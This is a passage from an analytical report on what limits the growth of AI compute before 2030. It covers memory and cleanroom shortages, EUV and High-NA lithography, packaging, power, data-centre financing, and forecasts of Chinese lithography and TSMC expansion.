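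All three profit when customers fear a shortage, as TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out. The signed contracts are better evidence than the forecasts because they bind the buyers, but they provide little evidence about 2029 or 2030.

Investors seem less convinced. When SK Hynix reported record profits in October, its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described worries that record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. Samsung is raising its chip division's capital spending by 62 percent in 2026 and plans another sharp rise in 2027. Prices are also rising more slowly. TrendForce forecasts quarterly price increases for general-purpose DRAM that add up to between 8 and 31 percent over 2027 (EconoTimes,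 *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). That is small by 2026 standards, but TrendForce doesn't expect prices to fall in any quarter.

A glut by 2028 would have to come mainly from weaker demand, because supply cannot grow much faster before then. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20 percent. AI can grow faster than that for a while by taking memory from other products. Suppose consumer devices use half of all DRAM, roughly their share in March by Dylan Patel's account. If total output grew by 20 percent and consumer devices used half as much as before, the supply for everyone else would rise by 90 percent. A year later, with the same growth in output and no further cuts in consumer use, it would rise by only about 25 percent. (In practice both figures would be lower, because HBM needs more wafer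 area.)

This shift has already begun. SemiAnalysis expected smartphone sales to drop from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly because makers of cheap phones can't absorb the cost of memory. Micron's phone and PC business was its only one to ship less memory in the latest quarter than in the previous one. Samsung's phone business has also started losing money, even though its parent makes memory chips.

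### Why a fab needs space before machines

Dylan Patel says that memory production is limited for now by cleanroom space, not by the supply of EUV lithography machines, which memory makers and TSMC both use. Chips have to be made in cleanrooms, which are kept almost free of dust, and memory makers have no room in theirs for more machines. He calls cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers waited for high prices before they started building, and a fab takes about two years, so he expects few useful new fabs before late 2027 or 2028.

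Memory makers' statements since then support him. Micron raised its spending plans for fiscal 2027, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said most of the increase would go into construction, largely to speed up work on cleanroom space for late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Samsung expects higher investment in 2027 to add little to output in 2028, because a company first has to build the fab, install the equipment and start production. It also says the next two generations of HBM will have larger chips with more layers of wiring, so each wafer will yield less memory.

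Memory makers have enough money to build more fabs. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the minimum it plans to invest in the whole year, and it will return 100 trillion won to shareholders. But it cannot buy a new fab that would open next year. The payout may also reflect caution, since SK Hynix lost money in the last downturn and has reason not to build for the highest forecast. Memory makers are looking for existing space where they can. Micron, for example, bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older types of chips.

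TSMC is short of capacity too. An executive at the chip designer Broadcom called TSMC a bottleneck in the spring, van Gerven reports. TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way, and its next two 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

In 2027, some chipmakers will probably be waiting for ASML's machines and others for cleanrooms. ASML's expected shortfall that year is hard to explain by a lack of cleanrooms alone, because chipmakers would be unlikely to order more machines than ASML can build if they had no room for them. Some have room, including Samsung, which has begun moving equipment into its new fab in Texas. Others may want machines for existing lines, since newer memory needs more EUV layers, or may want them early because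 installation takes months. A shortage of machines will matter much more once the memory makers' new cleanrooms open in 2028, because far more companies will have space to fill.

### Packaging

TSMC has expanded packaging faster than anyone has expanded memory. Its CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to the analysts' figures that Epoch AI used. Figures for 2026 and 2027 differ somewhat. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites TrendForce's figures of over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of over 130,000 and 200,000.

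Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Packaging is also fairly cheap to expand. 赵 writes in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* that packaging, testing, mask-making and related work together take 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's capital spending, which could reach $56 billion in 2026.

Packaging could still be tight in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month that year, 聯合新聞網 reports in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If the estimates for 2026 and 2027 describe capacity at the end of each year, and TSMC expands steadily through 2027, average capacity that year would be about 165,000 wafers a month on either set of figures. That is 8 percent below the expected demand, a gap well within the error of such forecasts.

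Customers can also use packaging companies other than TSMC. DIGITIMES expects two of them, ASE and Amkor, to process 466,000 wafers in 2027 with methods similar to CoWoS, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Many of those wafers are for server processors that no longer fit into TSMC's schedule. Amazon and Google plan to use Intel's packaging for some of their AI chips. Testing may be harder to speed up, since a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20 percent, a modest increase compared with those of memory makers.

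### Power

Dylan Patel thinks the industry can solve the power problem because there are many ways to generate electricity. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that utilities prefer, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fuelled generating equipment. Data centres can also run on ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Many of these cost more than a large turbine, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of owning an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

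The existing grid could supply more as well. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest day of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. If batteries or backup plants covered those few peak hours, he argues, data centres could use about 20 percent of America's grid, or 200 gigawatts. He concedes the regulation would not be easy.

Elon Musk is less optimistic about power. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the blades for one turbine he wanted would not arrive until after 2030, and he regards permits as another obstacle, which is part of his case for putting data centres in space. Dylan Patel would instead use less efficient generators and build in places such as rural Texas, where permits are easier to get.

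His answer is convincing for the next few years but less so for the growth he thinks the lithography machines could support. He counts only the power that servers draw, and cooling and losses add 20 to 30 percent. If chipmakers turned out 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, data centres would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of new supply annually, and the spare capacity in America's grid would last less than a year. EUV machines might support 60 to 140 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030. At that rate, the spare capacity would cover one to three years of growth, and on-site generators would have to supply the rest.

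Data centres also need builders. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 workers, and America has only about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel calls labour "a humongous constraint" and expects companies to have Asian factories assemble whole rows of servers, with their cooling and wiring. Construction remains a problem for now. In October 2026, Ganglani listed delays in building data centres among the reasons for investors' worries about AI.

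### Money

Somebody also has to pay for the chips and power. At Dylan Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, data centres for 60 to 140 gigawatts of new chips in 2030 would cost $3 trillion to $7 trillion. In 2026, companies were spending nearly $1 trillion on data centres in America. Patel says America has over 70 percent of AI data centres, so the world total was perhaps $1.4 trillion. To reach $3 trillion to $7 trillion in 2030, worldwide spending would have to grow by roughly 20 to 50 percent a year. TrendForce expects the big cloud companies to almost double their capital spending in 2026 and raise it by half in 2027, so the required growth isn't unusual by recent standards, but it would have to continue for four years from a very high base.

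Debt can pay for data centres that a company could not afford from its own profits, as Anthropic's expansion shows. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of it for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company set up for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of these chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

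Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports. They wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without its support, which they considered riskier and which will be repaid only after the other lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for the buildings at five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of servers. Google covers part of the lenders' losses on that debt if Fluidstack, the cloud company that leases the sites for Anthropic, fails to pay its rent.

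Epoch AI does not expect money to be the immediate limit, because lenders lent this much when Anthropic was far smaller. Higher interest rates alone would not change that. If the interest rate on the TPU debt were two percentage points higher, Anthropic would owe an extra $690 million a year, while its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. A fall in demand for AI is a bigger risk to the financing. Broadcom and Google would then earn less from TPUs just as lenders asked them to cover Anthropic's missed payments, and they might not want to guarantee the next deal.

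By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895 billion, including about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $110 billion for Amazon, Hindustan Times reports. About $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months, which Anthropic could cover from its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments even if it earned nothing. The remaining $825 billion is about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic can pay it only if it keeps growing quickly.

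Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. TSMC's shares reached a record on 5 October and Nvidia's did a day later, but both then fell. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that by the end of November an index of American chip shares had lost a quarter of its value in two months. AI shares fell again in early December. SK Hynix postponed the stock market listing of Solidigm, its American subsidiary, and blamed the slide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October that it was using up cash much faster because of AI.

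Falling share prices do not reduce spending by themselves. In the same weeks, Samsung announced that it would invest more in 2027, and the large cloud companies can pay for much of their equipment with income from their other businesses. Developers and smaller cloud companies are more exposed because they depend on lenders and new shareholders. Epoch AI published its case study in August, two months before the fall, so a bad market had not yet tested the lenders' confidence it describes.

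If funding ran short, cloud companies would order fewer chips, and chipmakers would delay fabs and need fewer EUV machines. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than forecast if American technology companies cut back. ASML already has orders for nearly all of its 2027 machines, so a cut would affect it mainly from 2028, when Dylan Patel expects lithography to become the binding limit. Chip orders would then be too low to reach that limit. ASML and its suppliers would probably also stop expanding, as they did after the Covid boom, so machines could run short sooner in a later recovery.

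As long as funding continues, memory is most likely to be the binding limit until about 2028, mainly because there are too few cleanrooms. The supply of EUV machines could become the limit once the new fabs open.

| Limit | When it is said to bind | Time needed to expand | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Around 2023 and in 2025; still tight in 2026 and 2027 | At least 7–9 months for equipment | Good for 2025; weak for 2028 onwards, since TSMC is expanding fast |
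| Power and data centres | 2024 and 2025; past 2030 for some turbines, according to Musk | Under a year for a data centre, much longer for large turbines | Mixed: construction still causes delays, but there are many other ways to generate power |
| Memory | 2025 to at least 2028; through 2030, according to SK Hynix | About two years for a fab, then time to reach full output | Strong to 2027, from prices and contracts; weak after 2028, when it rests on sellers' forecasts |
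| Cleanrooms | 2026 and 2027; into late 2028 for Micron | Two to three years | Good for memory makers, weaker for TSMC |
| EUV machines | From 2028 or 2029, according to Dylan Patel | Over a year per machine, longer for new production capacity | Strong that they did not bind in 2025; moderate for 2028 onwards, and only if demand lasts |
| Money | Not yet, but possible in any year | Lenders can withdraw within months | Good that it did not bind up to August 2026; uncertain since the fall in shares |

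## Can anything stand in for more EUV machines?

When packaging and power ran short, the industry found ways around the shortages within a year or two. A shortage of EUV machines from 2028 would hold back AI compute only if chipmakers could not find a way around it in time.

### Going back to 7 nanometres

In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry could not make AI chips in TSMC's older factories. When TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, it used DUV machines instead of EUV and split the finest layers over several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* counts up to 34 patterning steps for a 7-nanometre chip made this way, and nine with EUV.

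He argued that newer processes have improved chips less than people think. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. He put the B100, an early Blackwell chip on a 4-nanometre process, at a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many, and some of that gain came from better design. Per wafer the gain is smaller still. An A100 is one large piece of silicon and a Blackwell chip is two, so each piece does only about 1.6 times as much. (Dylan Patel gave Blackwell's speed as 1,000 or 2,000 trillion, so the gain per piece could be as high as 3.2-fold.)

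By Dylan Patel's wafer counts, using the 7-nanometre factories for AI chips would add less than the 50 or 100 gigawatts that Dwarkesh Patel thought it might. Dwarkesh Patel assumed that these factories can make about 150,000 wafers a month, each worth half as much as a modern one. A gigawatt of Rubin equipment needs about 61,000 processor wafers, so 1.8 million wafers a year would make 30 gigawatts if they were as good as modern ones, or the equivalent of 15 at half the value. Half is also generous in a comparison with Rubin, which does about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or eight times as many per piece of silicon as the 7-nanometre A100. At that ratio, using all the world's 7-nanometre wafers would add the equivalent of less than 4 gigawatts a year and leave none for their present buyers.

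Using older processors would not remove the need for EUV either, because their memory is also made with it. Memory accounts for roughly 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of AI compute, so moving every processor to 7 nanometres would cut the EUV work by about 60 percent. That would not allow any more AI compute while memory is the binding limit, which is likely until about 2028.

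Dylan Patel also objected that older processes fit less computing on each chip, so data has to move between chips more often, which is slower than moving it within one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread one model over 160 chips. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Patel pointed to Blackwell's twentyfold lead over Hopper, the H100's generation, on some inference work, although Nvidia makes both on the same class of process.

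That last comparison weakens his argument. If the process is the same, the twentyfold gap must come from design, packaging and networking, and a new 7-nanometre chip could include some of those improvements. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* measured the effect of networking alone by comparing Blackwell chips in a 72-chip rack with Blackwell chips in ordinary servers, whose links to one another carry an eighteenth as much data. At 125 tokens a second per user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip and cost 13 percent more per chip-hour.

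The size of the gap also depends on the test. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Blackwell racks with H100s. According to SemiWiki's summary, the racks achieved up to about 100 times the throughput when each user wanted tokens very fast. But the Blackwell chips in that test used 4-bit numbers, while the H100s used 8-bit ones. A chip designed today for 7 nanometres could also use 4-bit numbers.

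Dylan Patel grants that some improvements would carry over to older processes. Huawei, for example, already puts two processors in one package to make up for its older process. But he argues that any packaging technique that works at 7 nanometres will probably also work at 3, so 3-nanometre chips will stay better. A buyer who can't get any more of them, though, has to choose between a 7-nanometre chip and no chip, and Patel accepts that the industry might become desperate enough to use 7-nanometre chips. Even then, 4 to 15 gigawatts is a small addition to the 60 to 140 that EUV machines might support in 2030.

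Old factories may be more useful for their floor space. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that TSMC is converting some of its 28-nanometre space to 3-nanometre production. This eases the cleanroom shortage, but filling the space requires more EUV machines.

### High-NA machines

ASML's High-NA machines use the same light as its standard EUV machines but have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. This makes the smallest printable feature 40 percent smaller. imec's *High NA EUV lithography* puts the limit at lines 8 nanometres wide. (imec is a Belgian research institute that runs a High-NA laboratory with ASML.)

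A chipmaker that wants finer lines than a standard EUV machine can print in one pass has to split the layer over several passes, as it does with DUV. imec found that the tightest wiring in two future generations of processors would take three or four masks on a standard machine but only one on a High-NA machine. One layer of future memory chips would take at least three masks on a standard machine, compared with one on a High-NA machine.

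Whether this relieves a shortage of machines depends on speed as well. The current High-NA model exposed 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* (2026), while the best standard machine is rated at 230. If both fall short of those speeds by the same proportion in a real factory, one High-NA machine does the work of this many standard ones:

| Standard passes replaced by one High-NA pass | Equivalent standard machines |
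|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 |

Chipmakers have mostly judged High-NA EUV machines on cost. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, report IBM's finding that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one. High-NA therefore saves money only where one High-NA exposure replaces at least three standard ones. That test is too strict in a shortage, because a chipmaker that can't buy another standard machine gains capacity even where High-NA replaces only two exposures. The $400 million machine also costs little compared with the data centres that depend on it.

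So far, High-NA machines would reduce the number of passes on only a few layers. Patel and Koch count three such layers in Intel's next process, 14A. On each, one High-NA pass would replace three standard ones, saving six passes per wafer in total. High-NA will therefore do more to keep future chips from needing extra passes than to free the machines that make today's chips.

Large AI processors are also awkward to print with High-NA because its optics halve the area the machine can expose at once, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* explains. Each of the two pieces in a Rubin processor nearly fills a standard exposure, so a High-NA machine would have to print each piece in two halves and join them precisely, which engineers call stitching. Intel says it can do this. Masks twice as large would remove the need for stitching, and ASML's technology chief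 says in Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help address the chip* that they would raise productivity by 40 percent. The industry hopes to have the larger masks ready for production by 2033.

Memory chips are smaller, so memory makers plan to start using High-NA earlier. Samsung and SK Hynix will use it in production from 2028, while Micron has ordered machines but set no date, according to Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. TSMC long thought the machines too expensive. Techzine's *TSMC* (2026) reports that in April the company announced it would use standard EUV for A13, a process due in 2029 for making AI chips. In September, TSMC said it would use High-NA in volume production from 2030, according to ASML (2026).

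Intel is furthest ahead with High-NA, having processed more than a million wafers, including tests and research (ASML, 2026). In July it began selling laptop processors with a few layers printed on High-NA machines. Intel can print those layers on either type of machine, and its manufacturing chief, Naga Chandrasekaran, says in ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that this flexibility has increased output. High-NA machines can therefore add some capacity even when they don't replace multiple passes, although according to the table each is then worth only 0.6 of a standard machine.

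Evertiq reported in 2022 that ASML planned to be able to build 20 High-NA machines a year by 2027 or 2028. If it builds that many, and each replaces 1.8 standard machines, a year's output would replace about 35 standard machines, a third of the 110 planned for 2028. That figure is optimistic because customers had only ten High-NA machines running in September 2026, ASML expected to ship only four or five that year, and most layers don't need three passes. The machines were available 84 percent of the time in July, and ASML was aiming for 90 percent by the end of the year, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). Any relief before 2030 will come mainly in memory.

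### Other sources of light

Several groups want to replace the tin droplets that produce EUV light. ASML's light source turns only about 0.1 percent of the electricity it uses into EUV light, 凤凰网 reports. One alternative is a free-electron laser, in which a particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of alternating magnets. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. That light pushes the electrons into tiny bunches, which then emit much more strongly at the chosen wavelength, here 13.5 nanometres. One such laser could supply many lithography machines.

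A particle-accelerator light source would be far larger than ASML's, and a factory using one would need radiation shielding and mirrors that can distribute a very powerful beam without losing most of it. In *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, Tom's Hardware expects the technology to take a decade or more to compete in factories. According to a JPMorgan note cited in the article, ASML sees no reason to switch because its own lasers keep improving.

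A new light source would not remove the need for ASML's machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the plans of the American start-up xLight support the claim. xLight intends to pipe light from a free-electron laser into ASML's machines, which would still need mirrors from Zeiss and stages that move the wafer and mask. Brighter light makes each machine faster only up to a point, because loading and moving a wafer also takes time. If that takes about 6 seconds, as the figures for ASML's planned 1,000-watt source imply, even unlimited light would allow no more than about 580 wafers an hour. That would be two and a half times today's rated speed, a large gain if it came soon.

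Another start-up, Substrate, wants to build complete lithography machines that use X-rays. If it succeeds, chipmakers will have a second supplier, but Substrate has to develop everything that ASML and its suppliers spent decades on. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are working on a new laser for hitting the tin, which is a more modest change. They told Semiconductor Engineering that it could be 5 to 10 times more efficient. A more efficient laser would mainly save electricity, which doesn't limit the number of machines.

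### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk told ASML's employees in June that Terafab, his planned chip factory in Texas, would rely on their EUV machines and could not exist without them, according to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克為Terafab搶EUV機台鋪路！「現身」ASML技術大會大談半導體計畫*. He also plans to license Intel's 14A process. He likes free-electron lasers too, and when someone asked in August whether a huge ring in a video of Terafab was a particle accelerator, he replied "FEL FTW" (free-electron laser, for the win).

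Terafab will add to the demand for EUV machines. Musk eventually wants to make a terawatt of AI compute a year. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would take 3,500 machines, five times the fleet Dylan Patel expects in 2030 and 32 years of ASML's output at 110 a year. The actual plans are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* says the first machine will go to an experimental facility, and the main factory will start production in late 2029 and reach full output by mid-2030. As a large new customer, Terafab could still increase supply indirectly by persuading ASML's suppliers to expand or pushing TSMC to build faster.

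### When could China build its own machines?

Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so Chinese firms are trying to build their own. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when Chinese-made machines will reach large-scale commercial use. It covers DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips.

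The forecasters use ASML's history in two ways. The first is to add the time the world's industry needed to the date China started. EUV took 23 years, from an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020, and China's effort began in 2015 or 2021. The second is to match China's best machine to an old ASML model. A Chinese EUV prototype from 2025 resembles the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production.

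| Chinese machine in large-scale use | From the industry's history | From the closest ASML model |
|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nanometres | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nanometres | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The AI Futures Project treats the middle of each range as the median, which gives even odds of success by about 2035 for DUV and by 2038 or 2041 for EUV. It attaches no other probabilities and regards these dates as starting points for a forecast. (China already makes 7-nanometre chips, but with DUV machines from ASML.)

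A prototype is a long way from volume production because it only has to work once. China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines, and it produces EUV light but no working chips. A commercial machine has to print wafers day after day with few defects, and engineers can find most of its faults only by running it in a factory. ASML did this with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which are more experienced than Chinese chipmakers. Chinese chipmakers also avoid domestic machines whenever they can use ASML's, since poor machines ruin wafers. Volume production also requires a supply of every part and material, and Chinese firms make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings even for older DUV machines.

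China could beat these dates. It knows which of ASML's approaches worked, it has hired former ASML engineers, and its government will pay for years of work without profit. AI may also speed up the research, which the forecasters call a large source of uncertainty. Dylan Patel is more optimistic and expects entirely Chinese DUV machines by 2030, along with EUV machines that are not yet ready for commercial use. The forecasters' dates are based on a single company's history, so they could be wrong by many years. Even if China needed only half of ASML's 12 years, it would not have EUV machines in volume use until 2031, and it would then have to build hundreds of them.

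### More inference from each wafer

Chip designers can get more out of the wafers that existing machines produce. When SemiAnalysis tested a DeepSeek model on two Nvidia chips from the same Blackwell generation, racks of GB300 chips achieved up to 2.83 times the throughput of racks of GB200 chips. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 192, which let the operators divide the work in a way that would not fit on the older rack.

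Making the extra memory also takes EUV passes. If a Blackwell chip's EUV passes are split between processor and memory roughly as Rubin's are, 50 percent more memory adds about 20 percent to the passes per chip. On that assumption, throughput per pass rose up to 2.4-fold with no new lithography machines. That gain is the best case, at one particular speed per user, and it applies to serving a model rather than training one.

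Gains like this can arrive with the next generation of chips, without a new factory or a new kind of machine. But this one used 50 percent more memory, which is now the scarcest component. If Nvidia does cut the memory in Rubin Ultra, each processor will have less room for long conversations, which benefit most from extra memory.

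## How fast can the supply of AI compute grow before 2030?

The supply of AI compute is still growing very fast, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's H100 line led the growth in 2023, with quarterly sales rising thirteenfold, from 32,000 chips at the end of 2022 to 422,000 at the end of 2023, according to estimates Epoch AI made in January 2026.

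From the same January data, Epoch AI calculated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. Like the 2.5 figure, this measures growth in additions, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales, though it describes the result as growth in total available capacity. The 3.3 figure is higher mainly because it includes the surge of 2023.

According to Epoch AI, the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, when additions were 2.7 times as large as in 2024. After a surge in additions, the stock can grow faster than additions for a while because there are so few older chips compared with new ones. If additions then grow at a steady rate, growth in the stock gradually falls to that rate. This seems to be happening, since Li's figure for growth in the stock over the year to mid-2026 was 2.6-fold.

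Additions may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this but says it is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips have not slowed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The January data puts the figure for a year earlier at 0.8 million, so Google's quarterly shipments also grew 2.5-fold over the year.

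### Better chips, more fabs and a larger share

The AI compute that factories produce in a year is the product of three quantities:

additions = wafers made × AI's share of them × compute per wafer

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that new fabs raise the number of wafers 1.2-fold a year, that AI's share of wafers grows 1.8-fold as AI chips take wafers from other devices, and that better chips raise the compute per wafer 1.4-fold. He uses these factors, which multiply to 3.0, to explain why total AI compute triples each year. But they determine how much compute is added each year, and that grows 2.5-fold. If he is right about fabs and chips, AI's share has been growing about 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold.

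He attributes the 1.4 to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years. Nvidia has kept up that pace over the long run. Rubin's eightfold lead over the 2020 A100, per piece of silicon, equals 1.4-fold a year. Progress since the H100 has been slower, at about 2.5-fold in four years, or 1.26-fold a year.

Better transistors account for only part of this, and the rest has to come from chip designers. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that A14, a process due in 2028, will run 10 to 15 percent faster than the 2-nanometre process (N2) at the same power and fit almost 20 percent more onto the same area. N2 went into production in late 2025, so the two gains together come to little more than 10 percent a year.

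The factor of 1.2 for new fabs may be slightly low. The world's EUV fleet should grow by about 25 percent a year through 2028, and newer machines are faster, although newer processes also need more EUV passes per wafer. TSMC's sales also suggest faster growth. Its sales of 5-nanometre and more advanced wafers rose by nearly half between the first and third quarters of 2026, based on the revenue shares 聯合新聞網 gives for each process. At 20 percent a year, TSMC would have made only about 10 percent more wafers in those six months, so higher prices, fuller use of the fabs and seasonal phone orders would have to explain most of the increase.

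### How many wafers can AI still take?

AI's share of wafers cannot rise indefinitely. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) output to rise from 60 percent to 86 percent by the end of 2027, an increase of only 1.43-fold. After that, the share could grow by at most another factor of 1.16, which would bring it to 100 percent.

Both percentages match a March 2026 forecast by Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They expected AI to take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These shares are for the full year and include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. Phone makers will also give up some wafers without AI designers having to take them, because some phone makers were already planning to move to N2.

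These shares look very different from the 12 percent of advanced wafers that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. Much of the gap comes from AI chips moving to N3. Nvidia makes Blackwell on a 4-nanometre process, which belongs to the 5-nanometre family, so AI used little N3 capacity in 2025. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to N3, so AI's share of N3 would have jumped even if AI companies had bought no more wafers in total. The 12 percent is also a share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, a pool about three times the size of N3 alone, and it excludes the other chips in the servers.

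As a rough estimate from wafer counts, AI will use about a quarter of the world's advanced wafers in 2026 if supply grows by 20 percent. Phone makers ordered 437,000 N3 wafers, which can be at most about 40 percent of N3 output, so TSMC must make at least 1.1 million N3 wafers, of which AI takes about 650,000. If AI also uses as many wafers from older processes as AI chip designers bought in 2025, roughly 400,000, its total is a little over a million.

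AI's share could almost triple from a quarter before it reached 70 percent. That would take less than two years at 1.8-fold growth a year, and about two and a half at 1.5-fold. AI could therefore keep taking wafers from other products into 2028 or 2029, at least a year longer than the N3 figures suggest.

Some of this shift will look like new capacity. When TSMC converts 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, 3-nanometre output rises, but other customers lose 5-nanometre wafers. Anyone who adds the converted lines to fab growth and also counts AI's rising share of all advanced wafers is counting some wafers twice.

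Chiam and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of phone makers' N3 wafers for 2026 went to AI chips instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Either would provide about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the AI compute the world would add in 2026 if additions grew 2.5-fold. The extra chips would also need memory, which is even scarcer than the wafers.

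### What TSMC is building

TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues note that the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. They expected a lack of cleanroom space to keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years, even though it would run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

Spending has since risen sharply. In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent of it for advanced processes. In October it kept that budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, including $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It would have to spend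 another $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its budget.

Most of this money will produce chips only from 2028 on. The capacity that will matter sooner comes from earlier decisions. Besides the two N3 fabs due in Taiwan by mid-2028, Wei described these plans in October, as 聯合新聞網 reports:

- N2 output should more than double in 2027.
- TSMC's second fab in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule.
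- The second fab in Japan, which will use N3, should follow in 2028.

The doubling of N2 starts from a small base, since N2 brought in only 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Phone makers will also take part of the capacity.

TSMC is adding $100 billion to its longer-term plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Wei told analysts in July that the extra money would probably pay for four or more fabs, but that the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC has not published a budget for 2027 or 2028. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said only that spending over the next three years would be far higher than over the past three.

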